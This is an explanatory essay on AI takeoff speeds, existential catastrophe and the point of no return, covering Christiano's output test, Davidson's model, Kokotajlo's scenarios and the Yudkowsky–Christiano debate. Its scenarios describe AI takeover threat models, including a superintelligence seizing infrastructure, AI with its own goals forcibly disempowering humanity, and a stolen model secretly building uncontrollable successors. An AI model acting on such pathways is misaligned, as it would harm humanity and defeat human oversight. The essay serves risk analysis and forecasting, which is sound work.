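# Fast or gradual AI takeoff, and when an irreversible catastrophe could become unavoidable

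## What do fast takeoff, gradual takeoff and irreversible catastrophe mean?

In forecasts about AI, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about what it will look like. Some expect a fast takeoff, which lasts months or less and begins in a world that AI has not yet visibly transformed. Others expect a gradual takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the world before the most powerful AI exists. Older texts call a gradual takeoff "slow" or "soft" and a fast one "hard".

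People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one both take seriously the possibility that AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They disagree largely about how much warning there would be. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out in *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the moment when it is too late to act. It also leaves researchers less time to study AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe to work with.

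People who argue about takeoff speed may be arguing about when takeoff starts, how long it lasts, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps, or whether AI's abilities matter more than its effects on the world. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

A timeline is a forecast of when a given AI milestone arrives, and it is separate from how long takeoff lasts. Someone can expect human-level AI as late as 2060 and still expect a takeoff of one week. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, divides the two at the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. The time until then belongs to timelines, and the time from then to superintelligence and beyond is takeoff.

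Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in similar terms on the website Edge in 2009, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses almost the same definition in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

AI research is automated to the extent that AI systems, rather than human researchers, design and improve AI. What the AI Futures Project calls an "automated coder" does all the programming but doesn't necessarily choose what to try next. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also does the rest of the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the SAR threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. An SAR might be good at little besides AI research.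 Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known definitions of takeoff speed by duration. The duration runs from when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to when it is radically superintelligent. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The duration affects how people could respond. Decades would give governments time to pass laws and revise them when they failed, but in a takeoff of a few days, only preparations already in place would help.

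Other writers draw the boundaries differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. A three-year takeoff is therefore "moderate" for Bostrom and "slow" for them. This difference matters because much of the dispute is now about takeoffs within Bostrom's middle category. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes a typical fast view, on which AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating AI research. On the view she calls slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Hardly anyone on either side expects takeoff to last a century, although Cotra notes that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

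### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Progress is smooth, or continuous, if each new AI system is only somewhat better than the one before. It jumps if, for example, a single discovery takes AI from well below human level to human level or above in one step. Smooth progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

The term "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, admits to having long thought it meant a takeoff that needs more calendar time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A smooth takeoff may in fact arrive sooner, because middling systems would already help to build their successors, whereas if the decisive step comes as a jump, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Davidson similarly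 concludes that, for a given difficulty of building AGI (AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can), a faster takeoff implies a longer wait for AGI.

### Christiano's test

In 2018, Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual picture, proposed defining slow takeoff by world output, the total value of what the world's economy produces. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, output should double over an eight-year interval before it first doubles within two years.

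An economy that doubles in eight years grows by about 9% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, doubling in two years about 41%, and doubling in one year 100%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year and at that rate takes about 24 years to double.

Suppose annual growth in output runs at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, then reaches 100%. Over the four years before the last, output multiplies by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.6, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If growth instead stays at 3% until the year it jumps to 100%, output rises by only 13% in the four years before the jump, and the takeoff is fast. In the slow case, people live through several very strange years before output doubles in a single year. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, similarly describes slow takeoff as output growing by 10–30% a year before it accelerates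 further.

The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, almost any path would count as gradual, because the four years that end with a one-year doubling normally contain at least one doubling. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies the test with this condition to estimates of past world output. It finds one apparent exception between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years before it had ever doubled in 4,000, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not an exception. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though the records for the two known cases are thin.

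Davidson turns the test into a scale by dividing each doubling time by the next. If the economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical data he uses, the doublings between 1100 and 1913 have ratios between 2 and 3, and all those since 1913 are below 2. His best guess was that the transition to advanced AI would include a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, and he gave a chance of more than 20% that one would exceed 8. His best guess is therefore near the border between gradual and fast takeoff.

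### AI's abilities and AI's effects

Bostrom defines takeoff by what machines can do, while Christiano's test looks at what happens to the economy. Davidson names both kinds. Capabilities takeoff is the improvement of AI systems as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the transition from AI having a significant effect on the world, such as adding $5 trillion a year to global output, to AI having an effect at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

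A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. AI abilities might grow quickly while regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI out of most workplaces. If those barriers eased over many decades, the effects would grow slowly. Alternatively, abilities might grow for years while regulation holds back almost all economic effects, until an AI with goals of its own suddenly and forcibly disempowers humanity. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two and also the harder to forecast.

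Davidson measures capabilities takeoff mainly by the number of years from when AI could first readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could first readily take over all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year if they prioritized it, and that there is enough computing power to run the AI in place of all the workers doing those tasks. Davidson estimated that this takeoff would last about three years, and that superintelligence would follow 1 to 12 months after AGI. He measures the takeoff in impacts by the time it takes world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year.

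Even a perfectly steady rise in AI can look sudden in economic figures, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues. Imagine that AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows tenfold each year while everything else stands still. World output rises by 9% in the first year and 83% in the second, and in the third it more than quintuples. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although nothing about the AI sector's growth rate ever changed. (Output is an imperfect signal of AI's abilities for other reasons too.)

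### Catastrophes without recovery

An irreversible catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future. The concept comes from the idea of existential risk, which Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

An existential catastrophe differs from other disasters because its damage is permanent. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts risks by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk is crushing and affects all, or almost all, future generations. The two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu fall far short of this and scarcely register on a graph of world population. In 2002, Bostrom classed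 a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He did not mean that such events are acceptable. To show the value of recovery, he cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, since the surviving 1% could still have a future of perhaps a billion years.

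Extinction is only one way to lose that future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, which locks civilisation into a terrible form. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition. Both definitions, however, use "humanity" to cover any intelligent life that originates on Earth. If AIs replaced people and built a flourishing civilisation, it is debatable whether that would be an existential catastrophe under either definition. It would still be an irreversible catastrophe as defined here, because people would be extinct or powerless.

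Nobody can be certain that a loss is permanent while history continues. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship, secured by advanced technology, that has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. She argues that such a small chance of recovery should not stop it from counting as an existential catastrophe. "Irreversible" therefore has to mean that recovery is extremely unlikely rather than impossible.

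### The order of events

Forecasts of when AI will become catastrophic often refer to different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several separate clocks that people have in mind when they speak of timelines. The most important events, in the order in which writers on AI takeover usually place them, are these:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. Superintelligence exists.
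3. The point of no return passes, after which nothing people can still do would much lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. Takeover becomes visible, and AI systems are clearly in charge.
5. Humanity is extinct or permanently disempowered.

The gaps between these events could be almost any length. If automated research led to superintelligence within days and the superintelligence attacked immediately, all of the events might happen within a week. If AI research still had to wait for new chip factories, or if AI systems gained influence quietly while people continued to run their governments and companies, the events could be years apart. They could also happen in a different order, because the point of no return might come before superintelligence.

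A gradual takeoff could also come early. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in METR's measurements, was growing about tenfold a year, a smooth exponential rise of roughly 21% a month. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's general ability grew at the same rate, that automated AI research required 100 times today's level and superintelligence 300 times, and that the last event on the list came at 1,000 times. Research would be automated after two years, superintelligence would follow about six months later, and the last event would come at the end of the third year, all without a sudden jump. If ability grew threefold a year, closer to the pace before 2024, reaching the last event would take a little over six years.

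Christiano's own forecast is now of this kind. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

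## When does it become too late to prevent a catastrophe?

A catastrophe can become unavoidable long before it happens. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Toby Ord gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. The last moment when people could still launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food may come years before the impact. Ord recommends focusing on this "time of action". By his definition, the existential catastrophe itself happens then, because humanity has lost its future even though nobody has died yet.

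Later that year Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, applied the idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, quoting Ord's remarks. People often ask when AI might take over because they are planning a career, and a plan that takes ten years to have an effect is a bad one if the outcome is decided in five. Kokotajlo argues that they should count the years until people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, rather than the years until AI systems are in political control of the world. He describes three ways people could lose that ability before any takeover.

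In one scenario, a company has built an AI agent with superhuman abilities and still keeps it isolated. Nobody knows how to make such an agent pursue the goals its developers intend. Other developers are close behind and will release their own versions, and there is too little time to persuade them not to. The company could oppose those versions only with its own agent, which is no safer. The AI systems might need years to conquer the world, but people can no longer stop them.

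In another scenario, weak and narrow AI systems work throughout the economy and begin to drive a gradual takeoff. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They are also so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. A political movement for such limits might have succeeded a few years earlier, when fewer people profited from AI.

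In Kokotajlo's remaining scenario, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Factions with money and data use it so effectively that public reasoning breaks down, and nobody can convince governments or AI companies to take the danger seriously. He adds that the community of people who worry about AI might break up or become worse at finding the truth.

Two of these scenarios don't require superhuman AI, and in all of them the economy could still look fairly ordinary. In a later review of his own related work, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come well before or well after economic growth accelerates, and thought it would probably come before. If it does, people who watch for world output to double in four years, as in Christiano's test, could lose the chance to act before they see that happen. The scenarios make this order of events plausible but don't establish how likely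 it is.

### An exact statement

The point of no return depends on two probabilities. Let *N(t)* be the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, judged at time *t*, if nobody does more to prevent it than they already do. Let *B(t)* be the chance under the best plan still available at that time. A plan can have many steps, and it can include waiting for better evidence. The difference between the two is what people can still achieve:

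*D(t) = N(t) − B(t)*

The point of no return is the time when *D(t)* falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5 percentage points, and stays there while *B(t)* is still high. The condition on *B(t)* is necessary because *D(t)* also shrinks when a danger passes. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% whatever people do, they can do little to lower it, but they haven't passed the point of no return.

Ord's estimates are an example of a large difference. He told Wiblin and colleagues that existential risk from all causes over the next century was about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring it, and that a really serious effort could remove nearly all of that risk. The difference was therefore about 33 percentage points. His better-known figure of one in six is a forecast of what will actually happen, and assumes some effort but not the best possible one. Ord admitted that "business as usual"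 is hard to define. *N(t)* has the same problem, because existing efforts may grow or shrink on their own.

Because remedies take time, the deadline for starting one comes earlier than the danger itself. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI which nobody can control will arrive in month 24 and will then cause a catastrophe with a probability of 40%. The only good remedy is a safety method together with laws that require its use. It takes 18 months to put in place and cuts the probability to 10%, but it does nothing if it comes late. The last useful start is then

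24 − 18 = month 6.

Until month 6 the difference is 30 percentage points, and after that it is zero. From then on it is too late, even though the dangerous AI will not exist for another 18 months and daily life may be normal. Evidence has to appear before month 6 to persuade people soon enough, and earlier if they need time to argue about it. If the AI were due in month 15 instead, the last useful start would have been three months ago. With the original due date, an equally effective remedy that took only six months would move the deadline to month 18.

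In practice nobody knows the arrival date. If it is equally likely to fall at any time between month 12 and month 36, the value of the same 18-month remedy declines steadily:

| Month in which work starts | Chance that the remedy is ready in time | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 22.5 points |
| 2 | 67% | 20 points |
| 6 | 50% | 15 points |
| 10 | 33% | 10 points |
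| 12 | 25% | 7.5 points |

With a threshold of 20 points, the point of no return is month 2. With a threshold of 10 points, it is month 10.

### Does the loss of influence have a date?

No month in the table stands out as the one in which people lost control. Commenters on Kokotajlo's post objected that real influence is also lost gradually, so there is no single date to find. One of them compared the problem to catching a falling ball. If the ball is dropped from rest, a net that can stop it at 19.6 metres per second leaves two seconds to act, and a net that can stop it at twice that speed leaves four. When it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe likewise depends on the means available to stop it, so the question has no answer until someone specifies them.

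The same commenter suggested that humanity lost a little influence when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not set aside his other work to focus on the problem of controlling machines. Another commenter said that if safe AI turns out to be impossible, the point of no return was in 1837, when Charles Babbage was planning a mechanical computer.

Kokotajlo had already said in the post that people's influence might fade over several years and that the fading might have begun. He replied to the critics that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, not what they had in 1960, so the point of no return comes when most of their current influence is gone. Mowshowitz also expects a gradual loss with no single decisive moment, but still finds the term "point of no return" useful.

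For planning, this reply is good enough. Surgeons call a tumour inoperable even though the chance of a successful operation declined gradually, because they have to decide whether to operate. A threshold likewise turns a gradual decline into a date that people can use. But the objection shows that a date means little without a list of the remedies considered and who could carry them out. Two forecasters might agree completely about AI and still name different dates, because one thinks governments could agree on a treaty in six months and the other thinks they would need five years.

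The best plan in *B(t)* has to be one that real people could carry out with the knowledge and institutions they have or could still acquire. Without this restriction, a remedy would always count as available, because somebody could in principle type the program for a perfectly safe AI, even though nobody knows how to write it.

### A decisive event or an accumulation of damage

Kokotajlo's first scenario leads towards a takeover by a single very powerful kind of AI. Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of danger decisive in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or does damage that humanity can't recover from. It has access to systems that everything else depends on, such as factories and energy grids. Each resource it acquires makes it better at acquiring the next, and nothing is strong enough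 to stop it.

Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions. Each disruption affects only part of society, and society could recover from any one of them alone. Together they weaken society's ability to absorb further damage, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake evidence and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into important networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle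 to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The point of no return may come before the blackout, even though the blackout is the most visible event in this story. A society with reliable institutions might have recovered from the same attack. If rebuilding those institutions takes ten years and a serious attack is likely within five, most of the opportunity to prevent a catastrophe has passed before the blackout begins.

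One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that a collapse could be global, but gives much less support to the claim that it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered.

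The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh accepts that this would be difficult but argues that the complexity is a reason to develop better monitoring. She proposes separate bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. For decisive risk, she recommends central controls closer to those on nuclear weapons. She does not calculate how much damage would bring society to a critical threshold, and without such an estimate nobody can date the point of no return along this route.

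### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a slow route to catastrophe, called gradual disempowerment, that requires neither a blackout nor a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture survives only if people pass it on. Once AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without serving human interests.

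In the economy, people first lose their wages, then their role in making decisions. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and can exploit their psychological weaknesses. Governments come to rely on AI to draft laws and run services. Government may then work very efficiently while citizens have little say in it. Organisations that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't.

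Pressure in one area also weakens resistance in another. Citizens might want the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can use their money to influence the state and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people might not coordinate to stop the process, even if they noticed it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticizes the gradual disempowerment argument in detail. It argues that people who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. People with money would still decide which films and books succeed. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and could ask truthful AI assistants whether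 they were about to lose it.

On this view, the likely result is extreme inequality among people, unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they don't reliably pursue what people want. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Its author makes clear that this is a guess. A permanent oligarchy might still be an unrecoverable dystopia in Ord's sense.

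Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping humans in control sets an organisation back once or continually, and neither side has measurements that settle this. Imagine two rival organisations with the same resources. One tells its AI to become as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If the second organisation loses 10% of its resources once because of this condition, and both then grow at the same rate, it stays 10% behind and can survive. If the condition makes it fall a further 4% behind every year, it has half its rival's resources after 17 years and a quarter after 34. Critics expect something like the one-time setback, because a well-aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still let its owners decide how to use the gains. Defenders of the argument expect the setback to continue, because checking that an AI can be trusted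 takes time, and those who skip the checks move ahead.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out feedback that could hold it back, such as protest, political conflict and refusal to use the technology. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore provoke social upheaval before the AI exists, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

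If Jedlička is right, the path to disempowerment could branch or reverse, and *D(t)* could rise after falling. A successful movement to keep people in public office would make new remedies available. Conflict could also remove remedies, for instance by ending cooperation between governments. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the slow route is inevitable, but resistance might still come too late.

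### Why a slow process can have an early deadline

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual process leaves plenty of time. People would understand the problem much better once it began, and they would have powerful AI to help them, so much of the work can wait. By contrast, a takeover by power-seeking AI might become obvious only when it was too late.

The argument works if understanding grows faster than the ability to reverse course declines. Suppose a country hands most of its administration to AI and could return to human staff within two years if it started now. Experienced officials retire and nobody trains successors, so each year of delay would add a year to the return. If voters would accept at most five years of disruption, the last chance to decide comes after three years. Even after that, ministers might continue to sign every law for another decade, and services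 might be better than ever.

Everything in this example happens slowly, and there is no warning in the third year. Each step brings a visible benefit but removes a choice that people may never try to make. Slow progress in AI would probably give people more chances to notice what was happening. But the deadline depends on how fast they lose their options, and they can lose them early even when AI improves slowly.

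The same example suggests regularly testing whether people could still take over, by having an agency run without AI for a week. This would reveal much more about their ability to do so than measuring output or the quality of services, which would improve throughout.

### Three hard cases

An event can be permanent without making a catastrophe unavoidable. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a powerful AI model, the numbers learned in training that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. The company that trained the model can't make the weights secret again. Whether the theft makes a catastrophe unavoidable depends on what the model can do, whether the thieves have enough computing power to run or improve it, and how well others can defend themselves.

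Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the theft the chance of catastrophe was 20% with no further action and 5% under the best plan, and that afterwards it is 30% and 12%. The theft has done lasting harm, because even the best plan now leaves more risk. Yet the best plan now lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, up from 15, so people have more to gain from acting. *D(t)* measures how much they can still reduce the risk, not how safe they are. If the stolen model could secretly build uncontrollable successors within weeks, the best plan might be little better than doing nothing, and the theft would then be the point of no return.

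Ending dependence on AI could be possible but very expensive. Suppose that hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on AI systems, and that removing them would cost a tenth of national income for three years. People could survive this, so the dependence is physically reversible. A government with clear evidence of danger might well pay, as governments have accepted enormous losses in wartime. But if the evidence would never be clear enough, or if the companies concerned could always block the decision, the systems would stay in place even though removing them was possible. Kokotajlo's scenario of an AI-dependent economy is of this kind. Anyone who says that the point of no return has passed in such a case should specify whether they mean that people are unable to pay for the removal or unwilling to.

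In Toby Ord's terms, a dictatorship that falls after 20 years is not an irreversible catastrophe if humanity can still reach most of the good futures that were open to it before. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, he doubts that the Nazis could have made their rule permanent with the technology of their time, but thinks better surveillance and genetic engineering might make lasting tyranny possible.

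The point of no return depends on whether anyone can still intervene, as well as on how long the dictatorship lasts. If the regime builds an uncontrollable AI in its tenth year and nobody inside or outside the country can stop it, the point of no return may have been the day the dictator took power. It came later if other countries could still have intervened in the ninth year.

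## Why did some expect a sudden jump and others a gradual climb?

If the last AI systems before the most powerful ones are nearly as capable, the world will already have lived with dangerous AI for a while. If they are much weaker, people may get little warning. Both sides had made their main arguments by 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released.

### Machines that design better machines

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument for a sudden jump. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

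His premises don't determine how long the explosion would take. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better. If each design takes twice as long as the one before, because the remaining problems are harder, progress soon becomes very slow. If each takes half as long, the whole series takes only twice as long as the first design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to fill this gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He treated thinking as an investment, in which an AI puts mental effort into improving itself, gains some ability, and reinvests it. Whether this cycle keeps accelerating depends on how much ability each further unit of effort adds. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in history, above all in the growth of human ancestors' brains over millions of years, and saw no sign there that the returns to greater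 intelligence were running out.

He had already defended the idea of a sudden jump in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Hanson expected AI to change the world the way farming and industry had. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as a process in which many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Hanson thought a capable mind would consist of many separate tools and much accumulated knowledge, so no single insight could improve all of it at once. He also expected competing teams to trade and copy improvements, which would make it hard for any one team to outgrow the rest of the world.

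Hanson still expected large changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post that examines the arguments from evolution, describes him as expecting advanced AI to move the economy onto a steeper exponential growth curve. The post suggests that, by that standard, both Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano expect a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky later argued that events had refuted Hanson. DeepMind's program AlphaGo overtook the best human Go players much faster than people in the field had expected, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could perform many tasks with text. GPT-3 is good evidence against the idea that every ability needs its own tool, but much weaker evidence for a sudden jump, because a single general system can still improve steadily as developers make it larger.

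### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and summarised his case the same year in *Arguments about fast takeoff* with two premises: a worse version of something is easier to build, and a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. AI that makes the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year should therefore arrive before AI that can make it grow by 100%.

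Competition makes the weaker version appear. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of a written discussion, includes large parts of the 2018 essay with Yudkowsky's replies. In one passage, Christiano imagines a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, somebody could almost certainly have made enormous profits by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the world. The same reasoning applies to military power, since a rival could have spent less, sooner, on a smaller advantage that was still large enough to win.

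This argument depends on how many people are working on the problem. Christiano accepts that a newcomer with a large budget can leap ahead in a neglected field. He explains AlphaGo this way, as a large laboratory taking over a task where individual programmers had been setting the standard. He didn't expect the same to happen with AGI. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before the most powerful systems arrived. He thought that after so much effort, nobody would find a large, easy improvement that everyone else had missed.

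Yudkowsky's main objection is to the second premise. He argues that a system with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. No company before Amazon had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and ended up with a tenth of Amazon's value. No cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples are less damaging to Christiano than they look, since online shops and currencies attract users partly because other people already use them. A competitor can fail in such a market even if its product is nearly as useful. AlphaGo is a better example, because how well it plays Go doesn't depend on how many people use it.

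### The comparison with human evolution

Christiano considers the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. The two lineages separated a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech". Yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the environment.

Yudkowsky infers from this that a fairly small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's must have made it vastly more general, since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Selection favoured people who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear power stations. If a small change could do this once, other such changes may be possible, and AI developers might come across one.

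Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology. A group that accumulates knowledge can outcompete every other group, but an individual gains little by passing knowledge on. Evolution also doesn't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. An ability that isn't selected for can easily stay undeveloped for a long time and then improve very quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the beginning. He says an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would therefore look nothing like a chimpanzee, and that its owner could almost certainly have used it to dominate the world of 2018.

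Yudkowsky accepts that selecting for usefulness should change the curve. But he argues that a gradual takeoff requires AI to become general enough to double the world economy several years before it becomes general enough to end the world. In his view, showing that AI developers differ from evolution doesn't establish that it will.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* approaches the disagreement through the question of why other animals never developed much culture (language, imitation and teaching). If culture would have been useful to chimpanzees but evolution failed to select for it, a developer who aimed for it could probably have made steady progress. If culture is of little use until other abilities reach a certain level, developers who aim for it will run into the same jump.

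The post assigns a 45% probability to the first explanation, 40% to the second, and 15% to the possibility that culture was too complex for less intelligent animals to acquire. It also describes how a small change could have a large effect. If people pass a skill from one to the next and each has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, the chain lasts about ten steps on average before somebody makes a mistake. At 95%, it lasts about twenty. A slightly better memory could therefore double how long a group keeps its discoveries.

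Developers might also overlook simple improvements, as evolution did. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book criticising them. The post estimates a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. One commenter replies that usefulness should rise fairly steadily as long as developers judge every system by it, even if they aren't especially good at finding improvements. The post calls Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and shifts only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

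Pope later objected, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that the human jump came from culture. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, and only its genes passed to the next generation. Culture let people inherit some of what their parents had learned, which opened up an enormous source of information that had previously been lost.

AI developers are throwing away much less. They train most new models from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will repeat the jump that humans made, although it doesn't rule out a jump with another cause.

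### Missing ingredients and thresholds

One possible cause of a sudden jump is a missing ingredient, since a machine can have nearly everything it needs and still not work. Yudkowsky notes that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first powered aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An AI might likewise lack one idea about learning or reasoning and become far more capable once somebody supplied it.

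Christiano asks why anyone should expect AGI to depend on such an ingredient. In his view, single insights have contributed relatively little to AI's past successes. He also argues that if general reasoning is very valuable, developers will build even a slow, expensive version as soon as they can. The first general AI would then be weak and improve from there. Yudkowsky finds this quite plausible but doubts that the improvement would take years, because developers could immediately give a promising system 100 times as much computing power.

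Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for self-improvement is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons has fallen to about 1/22,000 of its starting value. If the average is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. A tiny difference between two reactors can therefore determine whether the reaction runs away. So when Christiano says that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it, Yudkowsky answers that it may come only a month before, or an hour.

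The comparison shows that a small difference in design can have an enormous effect. At 1.001, each generation of neutrons is only 0.1% larger than the last, but the reaction is fast because 10,000 generations take well under an hour. AI researchers may need weeks or months to build and test each improved system, so crossing a threshold wouldn't by itself produce a jump within an hour.

In a related argument, Christiano says AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If people are doubling AI's abilities roughly once a year, he sees no reason why AI would go straight from contributing less than they do to doubling those abilities in ten seconds. He expects the next doubling after AI overtakes them to take about a year, and later ones to take less time.

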